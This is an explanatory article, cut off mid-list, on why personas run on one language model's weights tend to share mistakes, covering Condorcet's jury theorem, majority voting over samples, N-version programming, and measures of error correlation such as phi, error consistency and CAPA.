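# Correlated errors among personas that share one model's weights

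## Personas, panels and shared weights

A persona panel gets several opinions from one large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer tells the model to answer a question as a sceptic, then as an advocate, then perhaps as an expert in the field, and a second program combines the answers by a vote or some other rule. The practice copies human institutions such as the jury and the second medical opinion. Those help because people make different mistakes, so a second doctor may correctly read a scan that the first misread. When two members of a panel tend to be wrong about the same questions, their errors are correlated, and the second member corrects few of the first's mistakes. Personas that run on one model have an obvious reason to share mistakes, since they all draw on the same stored knowledge. Experiments are needed to measure how often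 they do, and how useful a panel is if they do.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its input is text cut up into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks), and its output is a list of probabilities, one for each token that could come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far. To produce a whole answer, the software picks one token from the list, adds it to the end of the text, runs the function again, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

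Numbers called weights determine what the function does, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights, first so that the model predicts a huge collection of human writing (pre-training), and then so that it behaves as a helpful assistant in conversation (post-training). Whatever the model has learned about football or pharmacology by the end of training is stored in the weights. After that, the weights don't change, no matter how many users ask the model questions.

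The prompt is the text given to the model. It usually includes more than the user's question, such as the developer's instructions, documents and the conversation so far. The weights and the prompt together determine the probability of each possible answer, and a sample is one answer drawn at random according to those probabilities. Two samples from the same prompt can differ, and the answer that turns up most often is the modal answer.

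A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The software raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a model gives 60 per cent to one token and 40 per cent to its only rival, a temperature of 0.5 moves the split to about 69 and 31, and a temperature of 2 moves it to about 55 and 45. At 0 the software always picks the most likely token. The rival does not become the more likely token at any temperature. A higher temperature makes the text more varied but gives the model no new information.

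Differently worded answers can still have the same content. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, describes a test in which researchers gave an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, which should in theory produce identical results. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on how busy the server is, led to 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. Where they first differed, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", which includes Queens.

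Some developers no longer let users set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets it on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from October 2026, can return an error, and Anthropic accepts only the default on the older Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Someone who wants more varied answers from such a model can sample it again, which may not help, or change the prompt.

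### What a role changes

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) built a panel of three personas to judge whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. All three ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Chat, and received the same claim and evidence. The sceptic's prompt told it to look for contradictions, incomplete evidence and unsupported parts of the claim. The advocate's prompt let it accept a paraphrase or a direct inference as support and told it to reject mainly for clear contradictions or missing support. The domain expert checked names, quantities and whether the evidence covered every part of the claim.

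Switching from the sceptic to the advocate means replacing a few sentences of the prompt. The new sentences change the probabilities of the tokens that follow, so the advocate may well accept a claim that the sceptic rejects, and may sound quite different. They also change the activity inside the network. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites evidence that a prompt can strengthen or weaken such patterns.

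Personas that share one model's weights also share what the model learned in training, what it missed, its training cutoff, and any tendency to misread a certain type of question. Telling a model that it is a cardiologist does not teach it any medicine, but it may bring out medical knowledge that a plain question would not. This is the serious argument for role prompts. When one persona's prompt brings out a relevant fact and another's does not, the two can disagree about something that matters, and a panel can use that disagreement.

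### The model as a simulator of characters

A few sentences of instruction can produce a surprisingly rounded character. One explanation, which circulated on an online forum in 2022 and which Shanahan and colleagues developed the following year, is that the model is a simulator. On this view, it has learned to continue the writing of all sorts of people, so it can continue a text in which any sort of person speaks. The characters in its output are simulacra, which exist only while the simulator runs. If the prompt opens by describing a patient, careful doctor, the most likely continuation is what such a doctor would say.

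A role prompt leaves more than one character possible. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A player tells the model to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The model names something that fits all its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, because no object was fixed at the start. Similarly, a prompt to play a sceptic narrows the range of possible sceptics, and each sample shows one of those that remain.

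Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, which have only been pre-trained, and left open whether their account still holds after post-training. Marks and colleagues argue that it mostly does. They say that a model learns to simulate many personas during pre-training, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users meet by default. They liken the model to an author and the personas to characters in the author's stories. Part of their evidence is that the model internally represents the Assistant with the same patterns it uses for other characters in its training data. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains.

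A panel of personas looks a good deal like a panel of people. A well-simulated sceptic has a temperament, a vocabulary and what look like beliefs. With an equally well-simulated advocate, it will argue, concede one point and hold out on another, much as a human panellist would. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the simulator itself has any beliefs or goals, but they allow that a character can appear to have them if the role-play is convincing enough. The transcript reads like several distinct voices, so it is natural to count their agreement as one would count agreement among colleagues.

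The comparison with an author also shows how personas may differ from colleagues. Colleagues were educated separately, but the characters in a book all depend on what their author knows. Marks et al. imagine a story in which a character states that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, or may believe the claim. If the author believes it, making the character a chemistry professor will not help, and neither will adding a second professor to check the first. Similarly, Marks et al. think that when a chatbot miscounts the letter r in "strawberry", the Assistant is most likely wrong because the underlying model does not know the answer.

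### Ways of building a panel

The simplest panel has no personas. The same prompt goes to the model many times, and the most frequent answer wins. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) named this method self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled many responses, and counted only the final answers. With 40 samples from PaLM, a Google model of the time, voting raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5 per cent for a single answer to 74.4 per cent. Current models score far higher, but textbooks still include the method.

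Wang and colleagues proposed sampling many answers from one model and taking a majority vote, a method they called a "self-ensemble" to distinguish it from the older practice of combining several separately trained models. They supposed that sound chains of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, even by different routes, while faulty ones reach different answers. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same rationale, that incorrect paths are likely to "lead to random errors". If so, the vote can be right even when the model usually is not. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that reasons correctly in only 30 per cent of its runs. The correct answer still wins as long as those runs agree and the others scatter. But if the same model makes one particular mistake in 40 per cent of its runs, that mistake will tend to win, and drawing more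 samples will make that more likely.

A persona panel gives each member a different role instead of repeating the same prompt. The answers still need a rule to combine them, and that rule can favour one role. In Ji's panel, any two members who agreed decided the outcome, and the sceptic could block a claim only when there was no majority.

Discussion adds a stage in which the members read one another's answers before settling on their own. Ji's three personas first judged each claim alone, then saw all the first-round arguments and could revise their verdicts, so each claim took six model calls. In a critic design, one persona drafts an answer, another looks for faults in it, and the first revises or defends the draft.

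In a mixture of models, the members have different weights. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combined three small models, each from a different developer: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. A mixture takes more work than writing another role prompt, since someone has to run or rent each model, and the members may differ in quality as well as in the views they express.

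Each of these designs needs a scaffold, the program around the model that assigns roles, passes messages and combines outputs. Yang and colleagues describe each member of such a system by four features: the model it runs on, its prompt or persona, the way the software samples from the model, and the tools it can use, such as a search engine. A plain persona panel varies only the prompt. Yang and colleagues also propose counting "effective channels" instead of members, so that two members that reason in nearly the same way count as one channel even though they require two calls to the model.

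### A unanimous wrong answer

Shanahan and colleagues describe a model whose developer froze its weights before Argentina won the men's football World Cup in December 2022. The model cannot access the web or find out the date. When asked for the current world champions, it names France, who won in 2018.

Suppose someone puts this question to a persona panel run on that model early in 2023. The members are a sports journalist, a statistician, a historian of the game, a coach from Buenos Aires and a sceptic told to doubt answers that sound too easy. The journalist remembers the final in Moscow. The statistician supplies the score, 4–2 against Croatia, and the historian adds that it was France's second title. The coach also names France. The sceptic looks for a mistake, finds none and agrees. Five real people with those occupations would almost certainly not all make this mistake, because at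 least one of them would have watched the 2022 final.

Asking a model again will not expose a falsehood in its weights, because the model gives much the same answer each time, just as it does with a truth. By contrast, Shanahan and colleagues point out that when a model makes something up, its answers vary widely from one sample to the next. Rewriting the roles may not help either. In Ji's experiments, 49 of 120 test items stayed wrong under every set of role prompts.

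Suppose five personas are each wrong on one question in five. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong together on about 3 questions in 10,000, and a unanimous answer would almost certainly be right. If all five only repeat what the weights contain, they are wrong together on one question in five, and the last four answers add nothing to the first. The person with five votes for France cannot tell from the votes alone whether to treat them as five pieces of evidence or as one.

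## What the jury theorem assumes, and why samples from one model fall short

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about juries that sets out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Voting over a model's answers relies on the same reasoning. The theorem assumes that voters are competent, meaning right more often than wrong, and that they make their mistakes independently. Samples from one model often fail to meet both conditions at once. They are independent on any single question, but may be wrong more often than right. The model may be competent on average over a large set of questions, but its samples are then no longer independent.

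### Condorcet's theorem

The jury theorem concerns a group that chooses between two answers, one of them correct, by majority vote. Its competence premise is that every voter has the same probability p of being right, and that p is greater than one half. Its independence premise is that whether one voter is right does not affect the probability that another is. If both hold, the majority becomes more reliable each time two voters join a group of odd size, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time in a group of three, 73.3 per cent in a group of nine, and about 98 per cent in a group of 101.

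*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof that adding two voters makes the majority more likely to be right. The new voters can change the result only if the two answers are one vote apart. If the correct answer is one vote behind, it wins only if both new voters are right, which has probability p². If it is one vote ahead, it loses only if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². The correct answer is one vote ahead more often than it is one vote behind, by a factor of p/(1 − p). But p² is larger than (1 − p)² by the square of that factor, so the new voters correct a wrong majority more often than they overturn a right one.

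The majority's approach to certainty follows from the law of large numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to independent tosses of a coin that is biased towards the truth. With enough votes, the share that are correct settles close to each voter's chance of being right, so the majority is almost sure to be right if that chance is above one half and almost sure to be wrong if it is below. For example, nine independent voters who are each right 40 per cent of the time produce a correct majority only 26.7 per cent of the time, and adding voters makes the group worse.

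### What the votes must be independent of

Voters who never confer can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that votes are statistically independent just because no vote influences another. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but they may have heard the same witness, learned the same method or sat in the same overheated room. If one voter is wrong, that is some evidence that a shared factor misled them, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

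Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that Condorcet's theorem would suit jurors who each visited the crime scene and came back with a separate clue, whereas real jurors all hear the same evidence. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene, it may mislead every one of them. In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence. The votes are independent given the evidence, but not given the truth alone. Someone who knows that the defendant is guilty, and who sees ten jurors vote to acquit, should conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too.

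Suppose the evidence points to the truth in 90 per cent of trials, and each juror reads it correctly 70 per cent of the time. A single juror is then right in 66 per cent of trials (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). Adding jurors raises the jury's accuracy towards 90 per cent but no further, because extra jurors correct only mistakes in reading the evidence. If guilt and innocence were equally likely before the trial, even ten million unanimous jurors could not make guilt more than 90 per cent probable, which is not enough for a court that requires 95 per cent.

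Earlier work on correlated votes reached more hopeful conclusions. In a 1992 article, Krishna Ladha considered votes that depend on a few dominant schools of thought. Dietrich and List explain that in models of this kind, a growing jury still approaches certainty as long as the votes are not too highly correlated, though it takes more jurors. Each juror has some access to the truth apart from the school's influence, and a large enough jury can pool it. In Dietrich and List's courtroom, jurors have access to the truth only through the shared evidence, so correlation lowers the accuracy that the jury approaches as it grows.

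In a small jury, correlation can make a majority vote less accurate than a single juror. Three independent jurors who are each right 55 per cent of the time reach a correct majority 57.5 per cent of the time. If the correlation between each pair is 0.5, the formula in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) gives 53.8 per cent.

Repeated samples from a model are much closer to Dietrich and List's jury than to Ladha's. When the model has no search engine or other tools, every sample is based only on the same prompt and weights. Dietrich and List also assume that, whatever the evidence, each juror is more likely than not to read it as an ideal observer would. Samples from one model may not meet this assumption, because they may share a misreading of the evidence as well as the evidence itself.

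Holding every shared influence fixed makes the votes independent, but it also makes the theorem's other premise, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, hard to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between independence and competence. A person may be right about most questions of guilt in general and still be wrong about most of those in which a convincing witness is lying. The more precisely one specifies the circumstances, the more likely one is to find some in which the voters are usually wrong.

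### Why samples correlate across questions

The relevant circumstances are easy to specify for a language model. They are the weights, the prompt and the temperature. When these are fixed, each sample has the same probability p_q of answering question q correctly. The software draws each sample without using the text of any other, so two samples are independent on question q, and the probability that both are right is exactly p_q × p_q.

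A test contains many questions, and p_q usually differs from one to the next. Let m be the average of p_q over the test, which is the model's expected accuracy. If two samples were independent across the whole test, they would both be right on a share m² of the questions. They are actually both right on a share equal to the average of p_q². The average of a square minus the square of the average is the variance, so the excess is Var(p_q). Dividing by m(1 − m), the variance of a single right-or-wrong record, turns this into a correlation:

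phi = Var(p_q) / (m(1 − m))

The error correlation between two samples from the same prompt is 0 if every question is equally hard for the model. It is 1 if the model always gets some questions right and always gets the rest wrong, because both samples then miss the same questions. In either case, the samples don't influence each other. If one sample gets a question wrong, that question is probably hard for the model, so the next sample is more likely to get it wrong too.

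Suppose a test has 100 questions with two possible answers each. The model is right with probability 0.9 on 70 easy questions and with probability 0.2 on 30 hard ones. Its average accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The variance of p_q is 0.1029 and m(1 − m) is 0.2139, so phi is 0.48. On average, two samples are both wrong on 19.9 of the 100 questions, compared with 9.6 if their errors were independent. The table compares a vote over samples from this model with a vote among independent voters of the same accuracy.

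| Number of votes | Samples from one prompt | Independent voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 71.2% | 77.1% |
| 9 | 70.5% | 88.8% |
| Unlimited | 70.0% | 100% |

Nine independent voters would remove nearly two thirds of the errors. Nine samples from the model remove about one error in twenty.

### Where a growing vote ends up

The unlimited vote scores 70 per cent because it is right on every easy question and wrong on every hard one. The theorem applies to each question separately. More samples make the correct answer more likely to win where p_q is above one half, and less likely where it is below. However many possible answers there are, a growing vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is right.

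Accuracy in the table rises slightly and then falls because voting changes it at different speeds on the easy and hard questions. Three votes correct most of the errors on the easy questions, raising accuracy there from 90 per cent to 97.2. On the hard questions, they cut accuracy from 20 per cent to 10.4. Further votes add little on the easy questions and mostly remove lucky correct answers on the hard ones.

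Voting sometimes lowers overall accuracy. A model that is right with probability 0.95 on 45 questions and 0.4 on the other 55 scores about 65 per cent with one sample but only 45 per cent with an unlimited vote. Its average accuracy makes it look like a competent voter in Condorcet's sense, but it is slightly worse than chance on most of the questions, and voting over many samples makes it almost certain to get those questions wrong.

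Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the jury theorem that allows for such questions. In their version, larger groups are still more reliable, but very large ones are no longer infallible. The theorem requires each success rate above one half to be at least as common as the matching rate below it, so 0.8 must occur at least as often as 0.2. The test in the table doesn't meet this condition, because it has 30 questions at 0.2 and none at 0.8. When the condition holds, the majority's accuracy approaches a limit as the group grows. That limit is the share of questions on which voters are usually right plus half the share on which they are right half the time.

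Raising the temperature can lower phi without raising this limit. Suppose each answer in the 100-question test is a single token. At a temperature of 2, the model's success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.75 on the questions it usually gets right and rises from 0.2 to 0.33 on the rest. Average accuracy falls to 62.5 per cent and phi falls from 0.48 to about 0.16, so the samples look much more independent. An unlimited vote still scores 70 per cent because no question's success rate has crossed 50 per cent. The vote removes the mistakes added by the higher temperature but still gets the same 30 questions wrong.

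### What a second persona has to change

Two personas have separate success rates, a_q and b_q, on each question q. If the software samples them separately, the chance that both are right is a_q × b_q. By the same steps as before, the covariance of their right-or-wrong records is Cov(a_q, b_q). Phi is this covariance divided by the square root of m_a(1 − m_a) × m_b(1 − m_b), where m_a and m_b are the personas' average accuracies. If the personas have the same success rate on every question, this is the formula for two samples from one prompt, however different the personas sound. Making one persona five percentage points worse on every question doesn't reduce the covariance. For their errors to be less correlated, the personas have to differ in which questions they tend to get wrong.

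Suppose the sceptic has the success rates from the 100-question test, and the advocate also finds 30 questions hard, but the sceptic finds all of those easy. Each is still right 69 per cent of the time. They are both wrong on an average of 5.2 questions out of 100, compared with 19.9 for two samples of the sceptic, and phi is about −0.21. A large vote split equally between them ends up right on all 100 questions, because the average success rate is 0.55 even on the 60 questions that only one of them finds hard.

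This is the best case for a persona panel, and it depends on a narrow margin. If each persona's success rate on its own hard questions were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the average on those 60 questions would be 0.475. A large vote would then get all 60 wrong, even though one of the two personas usually answers each question correctly. If both personas find the same 30 questions hard, the limit is still 70 per cent. Only data on real personas can show which of these cases is typical.

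### Separately written programs

Software engineers had worked through the same mathematics in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical programs more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write a program separately from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The idea came from hardware, where spare components are a standard protection against failure. If the versions failed independently, the system could be far more reliable than any single version.

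Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, defined the difficulty of an input as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programs come from programmers picked at random, the chance that both fail exceeds the product of their separate chances by the variance of this difficulty across inputs. The programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They illustrated this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, where the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if they were independent.

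Even a modest spread of difficulty can greatly increase the number of versions needed. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input is one that more than a tenth of programmers would get wrong. Five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but it takes seventeen once the spread of difficulty is included. In another example, more than half of programmers would get a few of the inputs wrong. The failure rate then falls as versions are added, up to seven, and rises after that, just as accuracy in the table peaks and then declines. Eckhardt and Lee also proved that if there is no input that more than half of programmers would get wrong, a majority of several versions is on average at least as reliable as one version.

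Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with real programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

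Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 126 such tests would be expected if each program had failed independently at its own rate. On two tests, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is zero.

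The experiment covered one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it never works. The comparison with personas is still useful because the programmers differed from one another much more than personas on one model do. They were 27 people with different degrees and work experience, at opposite ends of a country, yet their early common faults all turned up at both universities. They shared a specification and a problem with some difficult cases. Personas on one model also share the question and its difficult cases, and they share the weights as well.

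*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that deliberately use different methods. It shows that this lowers the chance of their programs failing together, since an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. The sceptic and the advocate who find different questions hard are a similar case.

### A limit for correlated voters

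Real questions don't fall neatly into two groups with success rates of 0.9 and 0.2. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a smoother model. Each voter has an unseen score on each question, made up of a part that all the voters share, W, and a part that belongs to that voter alone, ε:

Z = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε

W and ε are random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A voter is right if the score Z is below a fixed cutoff, set so that each voter is right with probability p overall. W acts as the difficulty of the question. The latent correlation ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the voters' unseen scores. It measures how much of the score the voters have in common and is usually larger than phi for the same votes.

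In a very large group the individual parts cancel out and only the shared part matters. The majority is right when the question is easy enough for a voter to be right more than half the time, and wrong when it is harder than that. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a number below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, the cutoff is Φ⁻¹(p). The majority is wrong whenever √ρ × W is above the cutoff, so its error rate in the limit is

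error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

For voters who are right 80 per cent of the time, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 0.84. Li and Hai measured a ρ of roughly 0.58 between models from different developers. At that value, √ρ is about 0.76 and the error rate with unlimited voters is Φ(−1.105), or about 13.5 per cent, which is only about a third lower than a single voter's 20 per cent. The rate falls to about 6 per cent with ρ = 0.3 and to 0.4 per cent with ρ = 0.1. When ρ is close to 1, as Li and Hai usually found for repeated samples of the same model, the rate stays close to 20 per cent.

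This limit, like the one in the 100-question test, is the share of questions on which a typical voter is wrong more often than right. The formula also assumes that voters are equally accurate and share only one factor, which may not be true of real panels. It gives a rough estimate, and the figure for any particular panel may be quite different.

### Can a better rule use the correlation?

So far the rule has been a simple majority. But someone who knows how the voters' mistakes are correlated may be able to learn from the pattern of votes as well as the count. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, proved that in some cases all of the information is in the pattern. They study panels of language models that judge other systems' outputs, and they describe the votes with an Ising model, in which each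 judge has some tendency to vote yes and each pair of judges has a coupling that makes them more likely to agree or to disagree.

In one of their theorems, every judge votes yes half the time whatever the correct answer is, so a single vote carries no information about the answer. But when the correct answer is yes, the judges tend to vote alike, sometimes mostly yes and sometimes mostly no. When it is no, their votes split roughly evenly. A rule based only on how lopsided the vote is can therefore identify the correct answer, and its error rate falls to zero as the panel grows. A rule that assumes independence extracts no information from the votes, however many there are. A second theorem gives the same contrast for judges who are each better than chance. These judges sometimes line up on the wrong side, and a rule that assumes independence then counts their agreement as overwhelming evidence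 for the wrong answer.

The effect can also appear in a panel of three. In an example from Balasubramanian and colleagues, judges 2 and 3 tend to agree when the correct answer is no and to disagree when it is yes. If judge 1 votes no and the other two vote yes, the majority is for yes, but the agreement between judges 2 and 3 is evidence for no, and in this example it outweighs the vote count. Using the pattern of agreement also improved accuracy in their tests on real data with ten models from four developers. On the relevance of search results, a weighted vote that assumes independence was right 82.0 per cent of the time, and an Ising model with couplings that depend on the answer was right 91.2 per cent of the time. For judging whether text was toxic, the figures were 69.4 and 79.2 per cent.

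A rule of this kind could also improve on the majority vote in the 100-question test. With unlimited samples, the votes split 90 to 10 on easy questions and 80 to 20 on hard ones. Anyone who knew this could get every question right by picking the less popular answer whenever the split was 80 to 20. With nine samples, the best rule picks the less popular answer when the votes split 6 to 3 or 5 to 4, which raises accuracy only from 70.5 to 73.6 per cent.

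The trick works only because the model is a little less consistent when it is wrong. If its success rate on the hard questions were 0.1 instead of 0.2, every question would produce a 90 to 10 split, and no rule based only on the votes could tell a wrong majority from a right one, even if it used the exact correlation. Li and Hai prove a similar result for their model. If voters share a common factor both when the right vote is yes and when it is no, the error rate of even the best rule based only on votes stays above zero as the panel grows.

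A rule can do better if it uses more than the votes. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples with known answers not to defer to the more popular side, then had it compare the members' chains of reasoning at the points where they diverge. When the majority was wrong but at least one member was right, the model picked the correct answer up to 65 per cent of the time on school mathematics problems and up to 82 per cent on competition problems. The method works only if at least one member has found the right answer, so it could not have helped the panel that voted unanimously for France.

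## How to measure whether mistakes coincide

To measure how often panel members make the same mistakes, researchers give them the same questions, mark the answers, and compare the marks question by question. Accuracy alone is not enough, because two members who each score 80 per cent on 100 questions may miss the same 20 or have no missed questions in common. The several measures of overlap use different scales, so a pair that scores 0.25 on one can score 0.44 on another.

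### Joint mistakes and phi

Suppose a sceptic and an advocate each answer 100 questions with four options. Each is wrong on 20 questions, and they are both wrong on 8. That leaves 12 questions that only the sceptic misses, 12 that only the advocate misses, and 68 that both get right. The double-fault rate is the share of questions on which both are wrong, here 8 per cent. It depends on how often each persona is wrong, as well as on how much their errors coincide. For example, two personas that guess at random on yes-or-no questions have a double-fault rate of 25 per cent, even though their errors are unrelated.

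Phi corrects for the error rates. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p₁₂ is the double-fault rate, then

phi = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, with each wrong answer recorded as 1 and each right answer as 0. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the members miss exactly the same questions. For the sceptic and the advocate it is (0.08 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.25.

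The same formula can be turned round to give the joint error from the error rates and phi. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it for pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. They look only at claims that are in fact false, so p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts. The chance that both accept a false claim, in which case neither raises an objection, is

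p₁p₂ + phi × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims, both accept 4 per cent when their errors are independent, 8.2 per cent when phi is 0.26, and 9.8 per cent when phi is 0.36. (Those two values of phi are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured, by one of their methods, for models from different families and from the same family.)

Lowering phi from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint error by only 1.6 percentage points, and a slightly worse second model can cancel the gain. If that model accepts 30 per cent of false claims instead of 20, joint error at a phi of 0.26 is 10.8 per cent, higher than before the switch, so choosing panel members by phi alone can make the panel worse.

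### The limits that error rates set

Two members cannot be wrong together more often than the better one is wrong at all. If their error rates add up to more than 100 per cent, they also have to overlap somewhere. These are the Fréchet limits:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint error ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

If two personas are each wrong on 20 per cent of claims, the share they both get wrong can be anything from 0 to 20 per cent. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, one member of a pair is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent. Both would be wrong on 0.5 per cent of claims if their errors were independent, and on at most 5 per cent, ten times as many, if their errors overlapped as much as possible.

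The limits also restrict phi, which can reach 1 only if the two error rates are equal. In that example, phi is at most 0.69, even if the weaker member makes every mistake that the better one makes. If the error rates are 1 and 50 per cent, the maximum is 0.10. Two members of very different accuracy may therefore have a low phi even when their mistakes overlap as much as possible. Gorbett and colleagues correct for this by dividing phi by the largest value that the error rates allow. They also calculate the share of the better member's mistakes that the other one exposes by disagreeing, which is 1 − joint error / min(p₁, p₂). On yes-or-no questions with both error rates at 20 per cent, that share is 80 per cent for independent errors and about 51 per cent at a phi of 0.36.

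All of these figures need an answer key, but Gorbett and colleagues also found a lower limit on shared error that doesn't. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both do this share a mistake. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, both accept the false claim in 10 of them, and in 6 of those 10 both also accept the true one. The method detects those 6 shared mistakes. It misses the other 4 because at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which looks the same as a correct verdict without a key. If models rarely contradict themselves, the method finds few shared mistakes, even when there are many.

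### Which wrong answer

When a question has more than two options, two members can both be wrong and still disagree. This counts as a coincidence of errors when calculating phi, but different wrong answers harm a vote less than identical ones because they are easier to outvote.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. If models picked among the wrong options at random, they would agree a third of the time on questions with four options, and 12.7 per cent of the time on a second set of questions, most of which had ten. If the sceptic and the advocate pick the same option on 5 of the 8 questions they both get wrong, their agreement rate is 62.5 per cent.

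The comparison with random picking assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, but on most tests some are more tempting than others. If 70 per cent of wrong answers go to one option and 15 per cent to each of the other two, members who choose independently will still agree 53.5 per cent of the time when both are wrong. The agreement rate also does not measure how often both members are wrong, and on yes-or-no questions it is always 100 per cent.

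Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency to compare image-recognition networks with people. It starts from the observed overlap, the share of questions on which two members are both right or both wrong. Then it subtracts the overlap that independent members with the same accuracies would have, and divides by the largest possible excess:

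κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The expected overlap is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies. The sceptic and the advocate overlap on 76 questions out of 100, against an expected 68, so κ is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25. Their phi is also 0.25, because κ and phi are equal when the accuracies are equal. When the accuracies differ, κ is never further from zero than phi.

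When two personas are equally accurate, κ can be read as the share of marks one copies from the other, as Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. A κ of 0.25 is what we would expect if the advocate copied a quarter of the sceptic's marks, right or wrong, and made the rest independently. This reading doesn't hold when their accuracies differ, because the difference limits how high κ can be. If only one persona makes mistakes, κ is 0, and if neither does, κ is undefined.

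Researchers disagree about whether to use κ or the correlation coefficient, phi. Geirhos and colleagues left out the correlation coefficient because they considered it unsuitable for measuring agreement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, prefers phi because κ mixes how often errors occur with how dependent they are. Kohli wanted to know how much adding members improves a vote, and the formula for that requires a correlation.

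Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, object that error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Two models that are always wrong in different ways get a perfect score of 1. Their alternative, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), has the same form as error consistency but new definitions of observed and expected agreement. It also uses the probability that a model gives to every option, not just its choice:

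- Observed agreement: for each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, add up the products, and average over questions.
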